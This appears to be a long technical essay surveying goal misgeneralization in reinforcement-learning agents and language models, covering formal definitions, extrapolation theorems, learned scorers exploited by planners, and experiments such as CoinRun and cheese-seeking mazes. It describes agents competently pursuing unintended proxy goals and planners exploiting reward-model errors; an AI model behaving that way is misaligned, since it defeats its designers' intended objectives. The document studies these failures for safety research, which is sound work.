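Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be the coin or the end of the level, and the agent moves towards its goal 95% of the time. While both are to the right, the odds stay even however many steps we watch. If the agent then reaches a fork with the coin on one side and the end of the level on the other, and goes towards the end, the probability that its goal is the coin drops to 5%. If it does the same at a second fork, the probability drops to about 0.3%.

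Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on hand-written policies in a 20×20 grid. One policy started at random points and always walked to the square where the goal used to be. The formula gave it a probability above 99.9% of being an agent. Another policy wandered at random unless it crossed a memorized path, and the formula gave it a probability of 7%. The definition therefore separated goal misgeneralization from capability failure, at least where the possible goals were easy to list. They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

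The definition in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, needs no probabilities and isn't limited to reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting,

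1. the model is capable of what the intended goal requires,
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition is stricter than anything in the other definition. Shah and colleagues count the case as a capability failure if the model could not have pursued the intended goal. They also allow several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour and do not require the model to represent a goal internally.

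To apply either definition, we would need a theorem about outputs that covers every screen the agent sees during a run, including those its own earlier moves lead to.

### From distant limits to a fixed action

The limit theorems concern regression and classification. Applying them to an agent's choice of action goes beyond the published results, but the inference takes only a few lines.

Suppose the policy network is a ReLU network that gives each action i a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Far enough along a ray, at distance t, each score has the form s_i·t + a_i. If action i has a larger slope than action j, it overtakes j at

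t = (a_j − a_i) / (s_i − s_j)

or was ahead already, and it stays ahead from then on. With scores of 2t + 1 and 1.5t + 10, the switch comes at t = 9/0.5 = 18. At t = 10 the second action leads by 25 to 21, and at t = 20 the first leads by 41 to 40. With n actions and distinct slopes, the preferred action changes at most n − 1 times on this final stretch and then never again. If the agent instead draws its action from softmax probabilities, the first action has a probability of 50% at t = 18 and 99.3% at t = 28.

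The kernel result of Xu and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It allows the scores to deviate logarithmically from their straight lines, but a gap that grows in proportion to t eventually exceeds any such deviation.

Bounded scores usually lead to a fixed action too. If the scores approach different limits along the ray, as they can with layer normalization, then from some point on the action with the highest limit always has the highest score. Boundedness alone doesn't guarantee this, because bounded scores could keep crossing one another. If the outputs return to the optimal constant solution, the choice of action no longer depends on the screen. For example, a policy trained with cross-entropy loss to imitate a demonstrator who moved right in 70% of steps would also move right in about 70% of steps on any sufficiently unfamiliar screen.

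A fixed action usually means capability failure. A CoinRun agent that only moves right stops at the first obstacle it has to jump over. But the agent in the moved-coin experiment still got past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level, so its actions must have depended on what was on the screen. Goal misgeneralization requires this kind of intact skill, and the distant limits describe inputs on which the agent has mostly lost it.

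Shah and colleagues give an example of a capability failure after a large change in raw inputs. An agent that navigates a 3D world got stuck in one place near the top of the map when they flipped its observations upside down. They did not report the network's scores, so we can't tell whether these had reached any limit.

Unlike pixel values, some inputs can move far along a ray. Suppose a ReLU policy receives the raw number of steps since it was switched on. Once the count is large enough, each unit that depends on it stays permanently on or off, and each action's score becomes a fixed multiple of the count plus a bounded term that depends on the other inputs. If one action's score gains 0.002 per step, another's gains 0.001, and the situation can shift each by at most 50 up or down, then after 100,000 steps the first action scores higher in every situation, and the agent would ignore coins,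 walls and enemies.

### Fixed actions that are not failures

A fixed action can serve a simple goal, such as always moving right to reach the right-hand end of level ground. The two definitions treat this case differently. In the gridworld of Langosco and colleagues, a device sees only the type of cell ahead of it, and a quarter of all devices move right whenever that cell is empty. A straight run to the right-hand edge could be a shortest route towards at most 20 of the roughly 400 possible goals, namely the squares in the last column. The device explanation is therefore at least about five times as probable as the agent explanation, so the policy doesn't count as an agent. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, the same run is consistent with the goal of reaching the right-hand edge.

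The action may also be a command that another system carries out skilfully. A drone that responds to every unfamiliar reading with "return to base" gets home if its autopilot works. Designers can make the default cautious, as Kang and colleagues did with classifiers that abstain. An agent's default could be to hand control to a person. But a cautious default helps only if the new situation triggers it, and moving the coin evidently did not push the CoinRun agent towards any default.

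### A learned reward and a competent planner

The most important exception is an agent whose skill and goal come from separate components. The goal can come from a reward model, which is a network that learns to score situations and actions, often from people's judgements. It can also come from a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow an action. A planner supplies the skill by searching for the actions with the highest scores, using a simulator or a model of how the world works. If the scores become wrong on unfamiliar inputs while the planner keeps working, the agent can competently pursue the wrong goal.

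For example, suppose a robot moves along a track from 0 to 10, and its true reward at position x is −(x − 4)². The best position is 4, but the training data cover only positions 0 to 3. At x = 3 the reward is −1 and rising with a slope of 2. What the robot does next depends on how the scorer extrapolates:

- If the scorer continues in a straight line, it predicts a reward of −1 + 2 × 7 = 13 at x = 10. The planner takes the robot there, and the true reward is −36.
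- If the scorer levels off at 1, every distant position looks better than x = 3, and the planner has no reason to prefer one distant position to another.
- If the scorer returns to the average training reward of −7, the robot stays near x = 3 and loses only 1 compared with the best position.

Here a result about outputs does imply something about the goal, because the planner maximizes the output. The theorems' conditions also fit this case better than they fit images, because the inputs may be a few physical quantities that can move well beyond their training range. The planner also searches for inputs with high scores, so it will find any large overestimate within its reach.

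Research on value functions trained on a fixed set of recorded actions provides some evidence. This literature uses "extrapolation error" to mean overestimated values for unseen actions, a narrower sense than Xu and colleagues use. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined four datasets from simulated robots, in which recorded actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the largest permitted size. The actions with the highest learned value averaged 95% to 99% of that size, and layer normalization barely changed the range (94% to 99%).

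The paper attributes this to linear extrapolation, since an upward trend that continues past the edge of the data puts the highest value at the edge of the permitted range. This explanation is plausible but not certain. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, had also found that the preferred action always moved to the border, but left the cause open.

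Layer normalization limits how high the values can go, because the trained weights then set a ceiling for every action. But that ceiling can be far above the values in the data. If the ceiling is 50 and the highest value in the data is 5, an unseen action can still score ten times as high as any recorded one. The bound therefore doesn't support the conclusion that Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) draw from it in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, that unseen actions are unlikely to get much higher values than those in the data. Even a slight advantage is enough for a planner to choose the wrong action, so the values of actions far from the data need to stay below the best value in the data.

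*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* therefore adds artificial training examples that assign the lowest possible value to actions the robot could never perform, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. This tends to make the learned values decline outwards from the edge of the real data. Combined with layer normalization and larger rewards, the method matched or beat earlier ones on a range of tasks. It in effect uses extrapolation in raw coordinates to influence what the agent will choose.

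Kernel theory has also predicted when an agent's value estimates will diverge. A value function learns partly from its own predictions, because the target for one action includes a discounted estimate of the value of the best next action. Suppose an update raises the prediction for an action by 1 and, because the next action is similar under the kernel, raises the estimate for that one by 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target rises by 1.485, so the prediction is now further below its target than before. Repeated updates of this kind make the values diverge. In one run, Yue and colleagues used steps 450 to 500 to predict a collapse at step 605, and the network collapsed there. But an agent whose values diverge may well fail at everything, so correctly predicting divergence does not amount to predicting the agent's goal.

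*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) gives another kernel-regime result, which bounds the error of a value function inside the convex hull of the data and close to it, but not far outside. Unlike the hull of a set of images, this hull can contain many new inputs if states and actions have only a few dimensions.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests a learned scorer with a planner that uses the true simulator, so no failure can come from an inaccurate world model. At every step, the planner samples 256 sequences of 20 actions around those proposed by a policy that imitates demonstrations. It scores each sequence, takes an average weighted towards the high scorers, and executes the first action. Harder search means giving more of the weight to the highest scorers.

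One task was to open a drawer with a simulated robot arm. The imitating policy earned 898 points without any search, and hard search with the true reward raised this to 1,090. With a scorer trained on 500 simulated comparisons between pairs of clips, gentle search earned 707 and hard search 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 hard-search runs. Another scorer, trained on 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, agreed with 97% of the human comparisons held out from training. With this scorer, gentle search earned 851 and hard search 216, and hard search never opened the drawer.

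The two scorers led to different failures. With the simulated labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the data did not cover and stayed there. The scorer's estimate of the run rose as the true return fell, which fits an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. With the human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the scorer's estimate fell too. It is harder to attribute an alternative goal to an agent that does badly even by its own scorer. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good by chance and did not hold up when it planned again.

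More search did not always hurt. With 2,000 simulated labels, it became safe on the drawer task but not on a plate-sliding task. On a window-opening task, it helped with every amount of data, even though most of the situations were outside the labelled data. Bakshi and Bose did not measure whether scores grew linearly with distance, so their experiments support the general claim that a competent planner with a faulty scorer is dangerous, but not the mechanism in the track example.

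They also prove a guarantee that doesn't involve raw distance. Let e be the scorer's error on a plan and w the weight the planner gives that plan, scaled so that the average weight is 1. The apparent gain from search exceeds the true gain by the average of (w − 1)(e − ē), where ē is the average error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ·s, where σ and s are the standard deviations of the errors and the weights. If the planner always executes the highest-scoring of 256 plans, s = √255 ≈ 16. A plan that scores 3 units above average then has a guaranteed gain of 3 − 16σ, which is negative once σ exceeds about 0.19.

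To use the guarantee, designers need to know the scorer's errors on the plans the planner actually considers. Accuracy on ordinary held-out data is a poor guide to those errors. The scorer trained on 500 simulated comparisons ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns. Using half of the 500 labels for clips from the planner's own runs raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

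A planner can also go wrong because its model of the world is inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true. The paper proves that if policies may change their behaviour over time, any model that ranks them differently from reality is exploitable unless it rates them all equal. The proof shows only that such misranked policies exist, so a planner may never encounter them. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a planner with a learned world model and the true reward still outscored the imitating policy (1,013 points against 898), so the scorer was the bigger problem there.

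Wrong beliefs and wrong goals can also produce the same behavior. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a faulty world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some other reward function reverses it under the true model. If we saw an agent choose the worse policy, we could therefore explain the choice by either a faulty world model or a different reward function.

Even with a planner, the distant limits cover only part of the problem, because a learned scorer can fail without extreme raw inputs. Bakshi and Bose trained another scorer on 64×64 camera images, whose pixel values stay within a fixed range, and hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. The CoinRun agent's critic, a value function learned in training, rates the wall highly whether or not a coin is there, so a planner that used it would go to the wall. But when researchers make the wall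 permeable, the agent's policy keeps running through it, which suggests a different goal from the critic's.

### Alignment as function fitting

Some writers on AI alignment regard all of this as ordinary curve fitting, in which training fits a function to examples and misalignment is a failure to extrapolate from them. For example, a spring's stretch is proportional to the weight on it when the weight is small, so a straight line fits those measurements very well. A heavy enough weight deforms the spring, and the line no longer fits. The measurements don't show where this happens, and more of them in the same range wouldn't help much, so we need to know something about springs to predict it.

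Others go further and think it is misleading to look for goals inside a network. They argue that a regression line does not contain the squared-error formula used to fit it, so there is no reason to expect a network to contain its training objective. They think dangerous systems are more likely to come from people combining fitted functions with a search. A program that predicts how actions affect a bank balance, and searches for the actions that raise it most, may discover fraud without any hidden goal. This is again a learned score combined with a competent planner.

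Critics reply that the description rules out very little. An agent that searches for ways to reach a goal also computes a function from observations to actions. In chess, looking ahead is so useful that training may well produce functions that do it. We also know exactly how a fitted line continues beyond its data. Many functions fit a deep network's training data, so to predict how the network continues, we would need to know which of them training tends to select. Classical statistics has no measure of simplicity that predicts this reliably. Finally, a line is fitted to a fixed set of points, whereas a system that acts on the world influences the data it sees next.

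Observational equivalence shows that the function-fitting view is right about the limits of the data, but this doesn't make goals redundant. With the short description "it goes to the right-hand end", we can predict an agent's route through thousands of new levels. A complete list of the network's linear regions would contain the same information, but nobody could use it to make those predictions. Neither definition of goal misgeneralization requires an internal representation of a goal, so we can treat a goal as a summary of a function's outputs over many situations and leave open how the network computes them.

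### When the intended goal is undefined

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases in which the concepts behind a goal stop applying. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend those concepts to the new circumstances. We can find out how a spring behaves under a heavy weight by hanging the weight on it, but for some human concepts there may be no fact about how they extend to new circumstances.

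Sometimes a concept has one natural successor. Physicists had little room for choice when they carried energy over from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. Other concepts have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity, defined through energy and entropy, and to the study of how warm things feel. When the two differ, the original idea doesn't determine which one to follow.

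Armstrong gives a similar example for a learned reward. Suppose an AI gets reward for images with the label "happy". In training, the word "happy" appears on every picture of a smiling person and "sad" on all the others. The AI then becomes able to change the words. The reward could extend to smiling faces or to the word itself, and Armstrong wants the system to notice that the two no longer always match and produce both as candidate rewards.

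The candidates worth considering depend on what the system sees later. If every training image shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit would work equally well for classification. New unlabeled images, such as a zero above a one, show which features can vary separately. In CoinRun, screens with the coin away from the wall could show that the coin and the wall vary separately, but they would not show which of the two the designers want.

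In CoinRun the designers know what they want, but in other cases nobody may have decided. Armstrong's example is the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives, which he considers undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, with several possible answers for those who do. Extrapolation error, as Xu and colleagues define it, is an expected loss, and a loss requires a correct output to compare with. If the intended goal is undefined in a new situation, there is no correct output, so the extrapolation error is undefined too. A theorem could still correctly describe the network's output there.

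Both definitions of goal misgeneralization have the same limitation, since they compare behaviour with an intended reward or goal. Langosco and colleagues encountered a mild form of this limitation in a maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it usually went to the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines rather than gems.

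Filan objects that new circumstances arise all the time. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than ever before. Any value could be extended in the usual way or reversed once the chain passes a length it has not yet reached, and past experience fits both. Armstrong agrees that splintering happens constantly but would ignore reversals for which there is no evidence. Where several reasonable extensions remain, he suggests a cautious compromise, for example adding the logarithms of an outcome's scores under each. With two extensions, an outcome that scores 30 under both would then beat one that scores 100 and 1, since 30 × 30 is more than 100 × 1.

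Armstrong calls this compromise a placeholder, and it fails if two extensions are exact opposites, because whatever one gains the other loses. His answer to the blockchain example also relies on human judgement about which changes matter, which is information that raw inputs don't contain. By the support definition, every new chain length is outside the training data, even if nothing anyone cares about has changed. A ReLU policy that received the length as a raw number could still end up with a fixed action, just as it could with a step counter.

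## Experiments on game-playing agents

Researchers have trained several agents that pursued unintended goals when the situation changed. For each result, we can ask whether the raw pixel values, the learned representation or the training history would have predicted it. Langosco and colleagues reported the first such results for deep reinforcement learning, in four small video games, and later studies have changed the explanation for some of these results.

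The moved coin is still a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which is not quite accurate. The agent seems to have been moving right instead. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there.

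### Moved coins, moved cheese and spare keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer, and larger percentages reduced it further. The change barely alters the raw inputs. If moving the coin changes about 1% of a screen's pixel values, moving it in 2% of levels changes about 0.02% of all the values in the training data. But in those levels an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so the two goals lead to different rewards. In Aguilar and colleagues' terms, the difference ε between the coin rule and the wall rule is no longer zero.

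Even without such levels, the coin probably had some influence on the agents. An agent that cannot see the coin will still run into it sometimes, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often such an agent would miss it. Agents trained only with the coin at the wall missed a moved coin less often than this estimate.

In the second game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a block around the corner during training, and made the block larger. The mouse found randomly placed cheese more often as the block grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the block was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the reward.

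Scattering a few coins over whole levels helped a lot, while placing many pieces of cheese near one corner helped much less. The games differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that how widely the training examples vary in the critical respect matters more than how many vary.

The third game has keys and chests, and the agent earns reward only for opening a chest, which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent sought keys because of its training history, and it tried to reach the ones in the inventory because they look like keys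 in the maze.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) repeats the test with at most three reachable chests and counts the keys that agents carry, to check that low rewards come from chasing keys and not from lost skill. A language model can make a similar mistake without training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through text maps. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model might go for the key because of what it learned about keys in earlier training, but the prompt also explained what keys and doors do.

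### Whether the agent's features contain the coin

The CoinRun policy and its critic share a convolutional network, which computes a representation φ(x), but each has its own readout layers on top. They learned different proxies. The critic assigns high value to being at the wall, while the policy keeps moving the agent right. So even with complete knowledge of φ(x), we could not tell which goal the agent has, because the goal also depends on the readout.

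Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closest to testing whether a shift in raw inputs or in features signals that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. They trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and let it ask for help in levels where the coin had been moved. A second agent, trained on such levels, supplied the right move. They used 1,000 levels to test each method of deciding when to ask.

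At first the agent asked for help when it was uncertain which action to take, which was mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which scores how unlike the training data an input is. On the raw image, the detector did barely better than the uncertainty measures. The researchers suggest that the coin covers too few pixels to stand out. The detector did better on the agent's second-to-last layer, but only about as well as asking at random moments, and its requests had no visible connection to the coin.

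To find out whether any method could do better, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The policy that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both reached the coin more often than any earlier method, but only the first used the coin to decide when to ask.

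Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features may not represent the coin at all. This would be the case described earlier, where φ discards the coin and a theorem about the readout correctly guarantees the wrong behaviour. But the evidence is indirect, since a helper may fail to use information that is present but hard to extract. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also did better than coin-blind ones. A direct test would train a small classifier to read the coin's position from the features.

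### Colour channels and random seeds

In the fourth game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. The line appeared at random places, so the agent could not use location as a proxy. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have generalized by colour rather than shape.

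Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely removed the gem about a fifth of the time and the line about half the time, so the agent often had no line in its input to choose.

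Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects always remain visible, trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million runs. Agents within each group of at least 100 differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. With a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

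The way a screen encodes colour explains this. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and yellow is full red plus full green. On a black background, the three channels contain the following.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
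| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and earn the same reward. If it relies on green, it can't detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. It can detect a green line, so it can choose the familiar shape over the gem. For an agent that relies on red, the results for red and green lines are reversed. So an apparent preference for colour or shape can come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

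Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on 100 agents with black backgrounds. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The R² was 0.56, so the channel accounts for just over half of the variation, and something else also affects the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape.

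Agents whose training goal was a red line on black split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, a result that also remains unexplained. They could detect the red line only through the red channel, where a yellow line looks identical, so we would expect them to choose the yellow line. The green part of the yellow line may affect the policy through weights that training had little reason to adjust, so that their random starting values determine the choice.

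The encoding of raw inputs can thus decide what an agent pursues, which is a reason to pay attention to raw coordinates but gives the theorems little support. A red line and a green line are equally far from the yellow one, since each differs from it by 255 in one channel at every pixel. Roughly equal numbers of agents preferred each line, and a theorem about distance could not predict which one a given agent would prefer. Nor could architecture or task, which were the same for all the agents. The kernel results of Ziomek and colleagues describe the output averaged over random starting weights. If half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, this average shows no preference, even when individual agents have strong ones.

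Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If that rate is typical, a test of 100 agents has only about an 18% chance of including such an agent.

A better encoding would remove the accident with the colour channels but not the underlying ambiguity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents that receive descriptions of objects instead of pixels on 15 modified versions of games. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but they still failed at most of the gameplay changes, even though these made the games simpler. The paper attributes such failures to shortcuts learned in training. Low scores alone don't show whether the agents skilfully pursued a wrong goal or just lost their skill.

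### Editing a goal inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of one of the cheese-seeking networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese in the 5×5 block at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the corner, and occasionally to neither.

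Mini and colleagues considered about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, which removes almost two fifths of the errors. It used the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the cheese, along with the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

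The best single predictor, at 77.5%, was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the training block. This is a distance from the training data, measured by the cheese's position. Distance in pixel values would be of little use here, because moving the cheese 5 squares changes about as many pixels as moving it 20. Either way, the cheese disappears from one square and appears in another.

The results also bear on whether the agent has one goal or several. Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still predicted the agent's choice after they controlled for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracts the agent more than the length of the route would justify. They infer that the agent has several goals and that seeing the cheese nearby activates one of them. This seems more plausible than a single consistent reward function.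 Such a function could produce the switching if it rewarded reaching either place and discounted later rewards, but then only the number of steps should affect the choice.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16×16 values. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that are most active where the cheese is. To test them, they replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

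Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising one activation out of 32,768. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Control was far from complete, and locations away from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. They measured control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to a target. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per move, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

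Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner had an effect only when they added it. If the action scores depended linearly on the activations, adding a vector would change each score by as much as subtracting it, in the opposite direction. The asymmetry is some evidence against a linear readout, although probabilities close to 0 or 1 could also hide part of an effect. Both edits worked at once without interfering, which fits the idea that the two goals have partly separate machinery.

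These experiments show that the network represents the location of one target and uses it to choose moves, but not that the goal itself is stored in that representation. Editing an activation may simply make the agent act as if there were cheese somewhere else, which would change something like a belief and leave the attraction to cheese unchanged. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the cheese vector is often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network.

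A newer experiment on a robot is open to the same two readings. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They left the instruction unchanged but replaced the model's internal features of one goal word with those of another. In 15 of 20 simulated runs, the robot then carried out the other task, such as picking up a different bowl. Edits that changed an object's location worked up to layer 6, while edits that changed which object to take worked only up to layer 2. When the researchers also replaced the activations for the camera image, both kinds worked up to layer 13. The raw input was the same with and without the edit, so nobody could have predicted the change in the robot's target from the input alone. But the robot may still have been following instructions and misread one.

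### Forecasting goals from training history

So far, the best predictions of agents' goals have come from their training histories. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes, and then trained many of them further on a second object. Counting variations such as adding distracting objects, they had 298 agents. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen as goals.

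The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, and used the scores to predict held-out choices, correctly identifying the more popular object in 90% of clear cases. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier yellow gem result, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses mostly sought crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly sought red objects. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

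Their model predicts these preferences from a list of the training goals. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and that training on a goal g raises the value of g to a fixed level v. If V₁ is the agent's value for each object before a stage of training, the value of any object o afterwards is approximately

V₂(o) = V₁(o) + [K(o, g) / K(g, g)] · (v − V₁(g)),

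where K measures the similarity of two objects. This has the same form as the kernel formula for a network that learns one task after another, with a single training example per task.

With v = 1, initial values of zero and the similarities that Brown and Young fitted, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.63. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.42 and the blue cross has −0.16. Training on the red cross then raises its value by only 0.58, so the blue cross ends at −0.16 + 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 0.20. An early goal that shares a feature with a later one thus leaves less for the agent to learn about the new feature. Brown and Young also observed this effect in their agents.

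The full model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. It identified the object that an agent reached more often in 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young considered only runs that reached one of the two objects. On the first measure, a version that used only the last training goal was 77% accurate and one that ignored the order of the stages was 87% accurate, so earlier goals matter, but their order matters much less. The fit was almost as good on held-out training histories.

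This is good evidence that a kernel-type formula can forecast goals. However, its inputs are colours and shapes, not pixels, and Brown and Young fitted the similarities to the behaviour of trained agents. Nobody could have computed these similarities from the architecture beforehand. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, and the colour-channel experiments suggest that some of the remaining errors may be due to chance.

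No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured both the shift in an agent's features and its choice of goal. Brown and Young did not measure similarity in the agents' activations. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map and planned moves from their agent's activations, but did not report how far those activations had moved from familiar ones. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures unfamiliarity in a policy's features and finds that these features predict failure better than raw observations do, but it predicts only whether a robot will fail, not what it will pursue instead. Researchers could fill this gap in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the wall in steps, recording φ(x) at each one, and checking whether the change in φ(x) predicts where the agent goes.

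## Language models: text inputs and fine-tuning

The input-space theorems suit a language model's text inputs even less than they suit images. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It looks up a vector of numbers for each token, passes these vectors through many layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An agent built on such a model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action as text.

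### Why text has no distant inputs

A list of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 sequences of 1,000 tokens. Because this number is finite, the model's outputs have a maximum whatever its architecture, and the upper bound that layer normalization provides adds little. Text inputs also have no ray along which to extrapolate. Multiplying a token's vector by ten does not, in general, give the vector of any token, and multiplying its position in the list by ten gives an unrelated word.

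The standard architecture, the transformer, doesn't meet the assumptions of Hein and colleagues either. Their argument applies only to piecewise linear networks, and two steps in a transformer's attention layers, which let each token draw on information from others, are not piecewise linear. An attention layer first scores pairs of tokens by multiplying two vectors that both depend on the input. It then exponentiates the scores and uses them as weights in an average.

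If we treat the token vectors themselves as inputs, we can multiply one by a growing factor α. In a common design, each layer normalizes what it receives and adds its result to a running total. If we enlarge the last token's vector, the total grows with α but the layers' contributions stay bounded. After the final normalization, almost nothing remains except the direction of the original vector, so the prediction approaches a limit that depends only on the last token. This holds for distant inputs, but no prompt can produce them.

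The idea of training support doesn't help much either. Web text is so noisy that one could argue every short string is in the support, in which case a model never extrapolates. Yet almost every long prompt puts familiar tokens in an order that is absent from the training data, and that order can describe a situation that is also new.

Small changes can matter as much in text as in images. Adding "do not" to the instruction "delete the old backups" reverses the right action. The right action stays the same when the instruction is translated into French, even though nearly every token changes.

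### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Kernel theory is more likely to describe language models during fine-tuning, when developers take a model already trained on a huge amount of text and train it further on a small dataset. The earlier objection was that features cannot change in the kernel regime, but they don't need to change during fine-tuning because the model learned them in pretraining.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked out when this description holds. Their kernel K is the NTK with its gradients taken at the pretrained weights instead of at random starting weights. If one step of gradient descent on a training text x′ changes the weights only slightly, the output for any other text x, such as the score of a particular answer, changes by about

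−η·χ·K(x, x′).

Here η is the step size and χ measures how strongly the loss at x′ depends on the output. Malladi and colleagues say that training shows kernel behaviour if outputs change approximately linearly with the weights and the gradients stay about the same as before training. The formula does not include the distance between the raw inputs, so two texts that share no words can have a large K if the same weights affect both.

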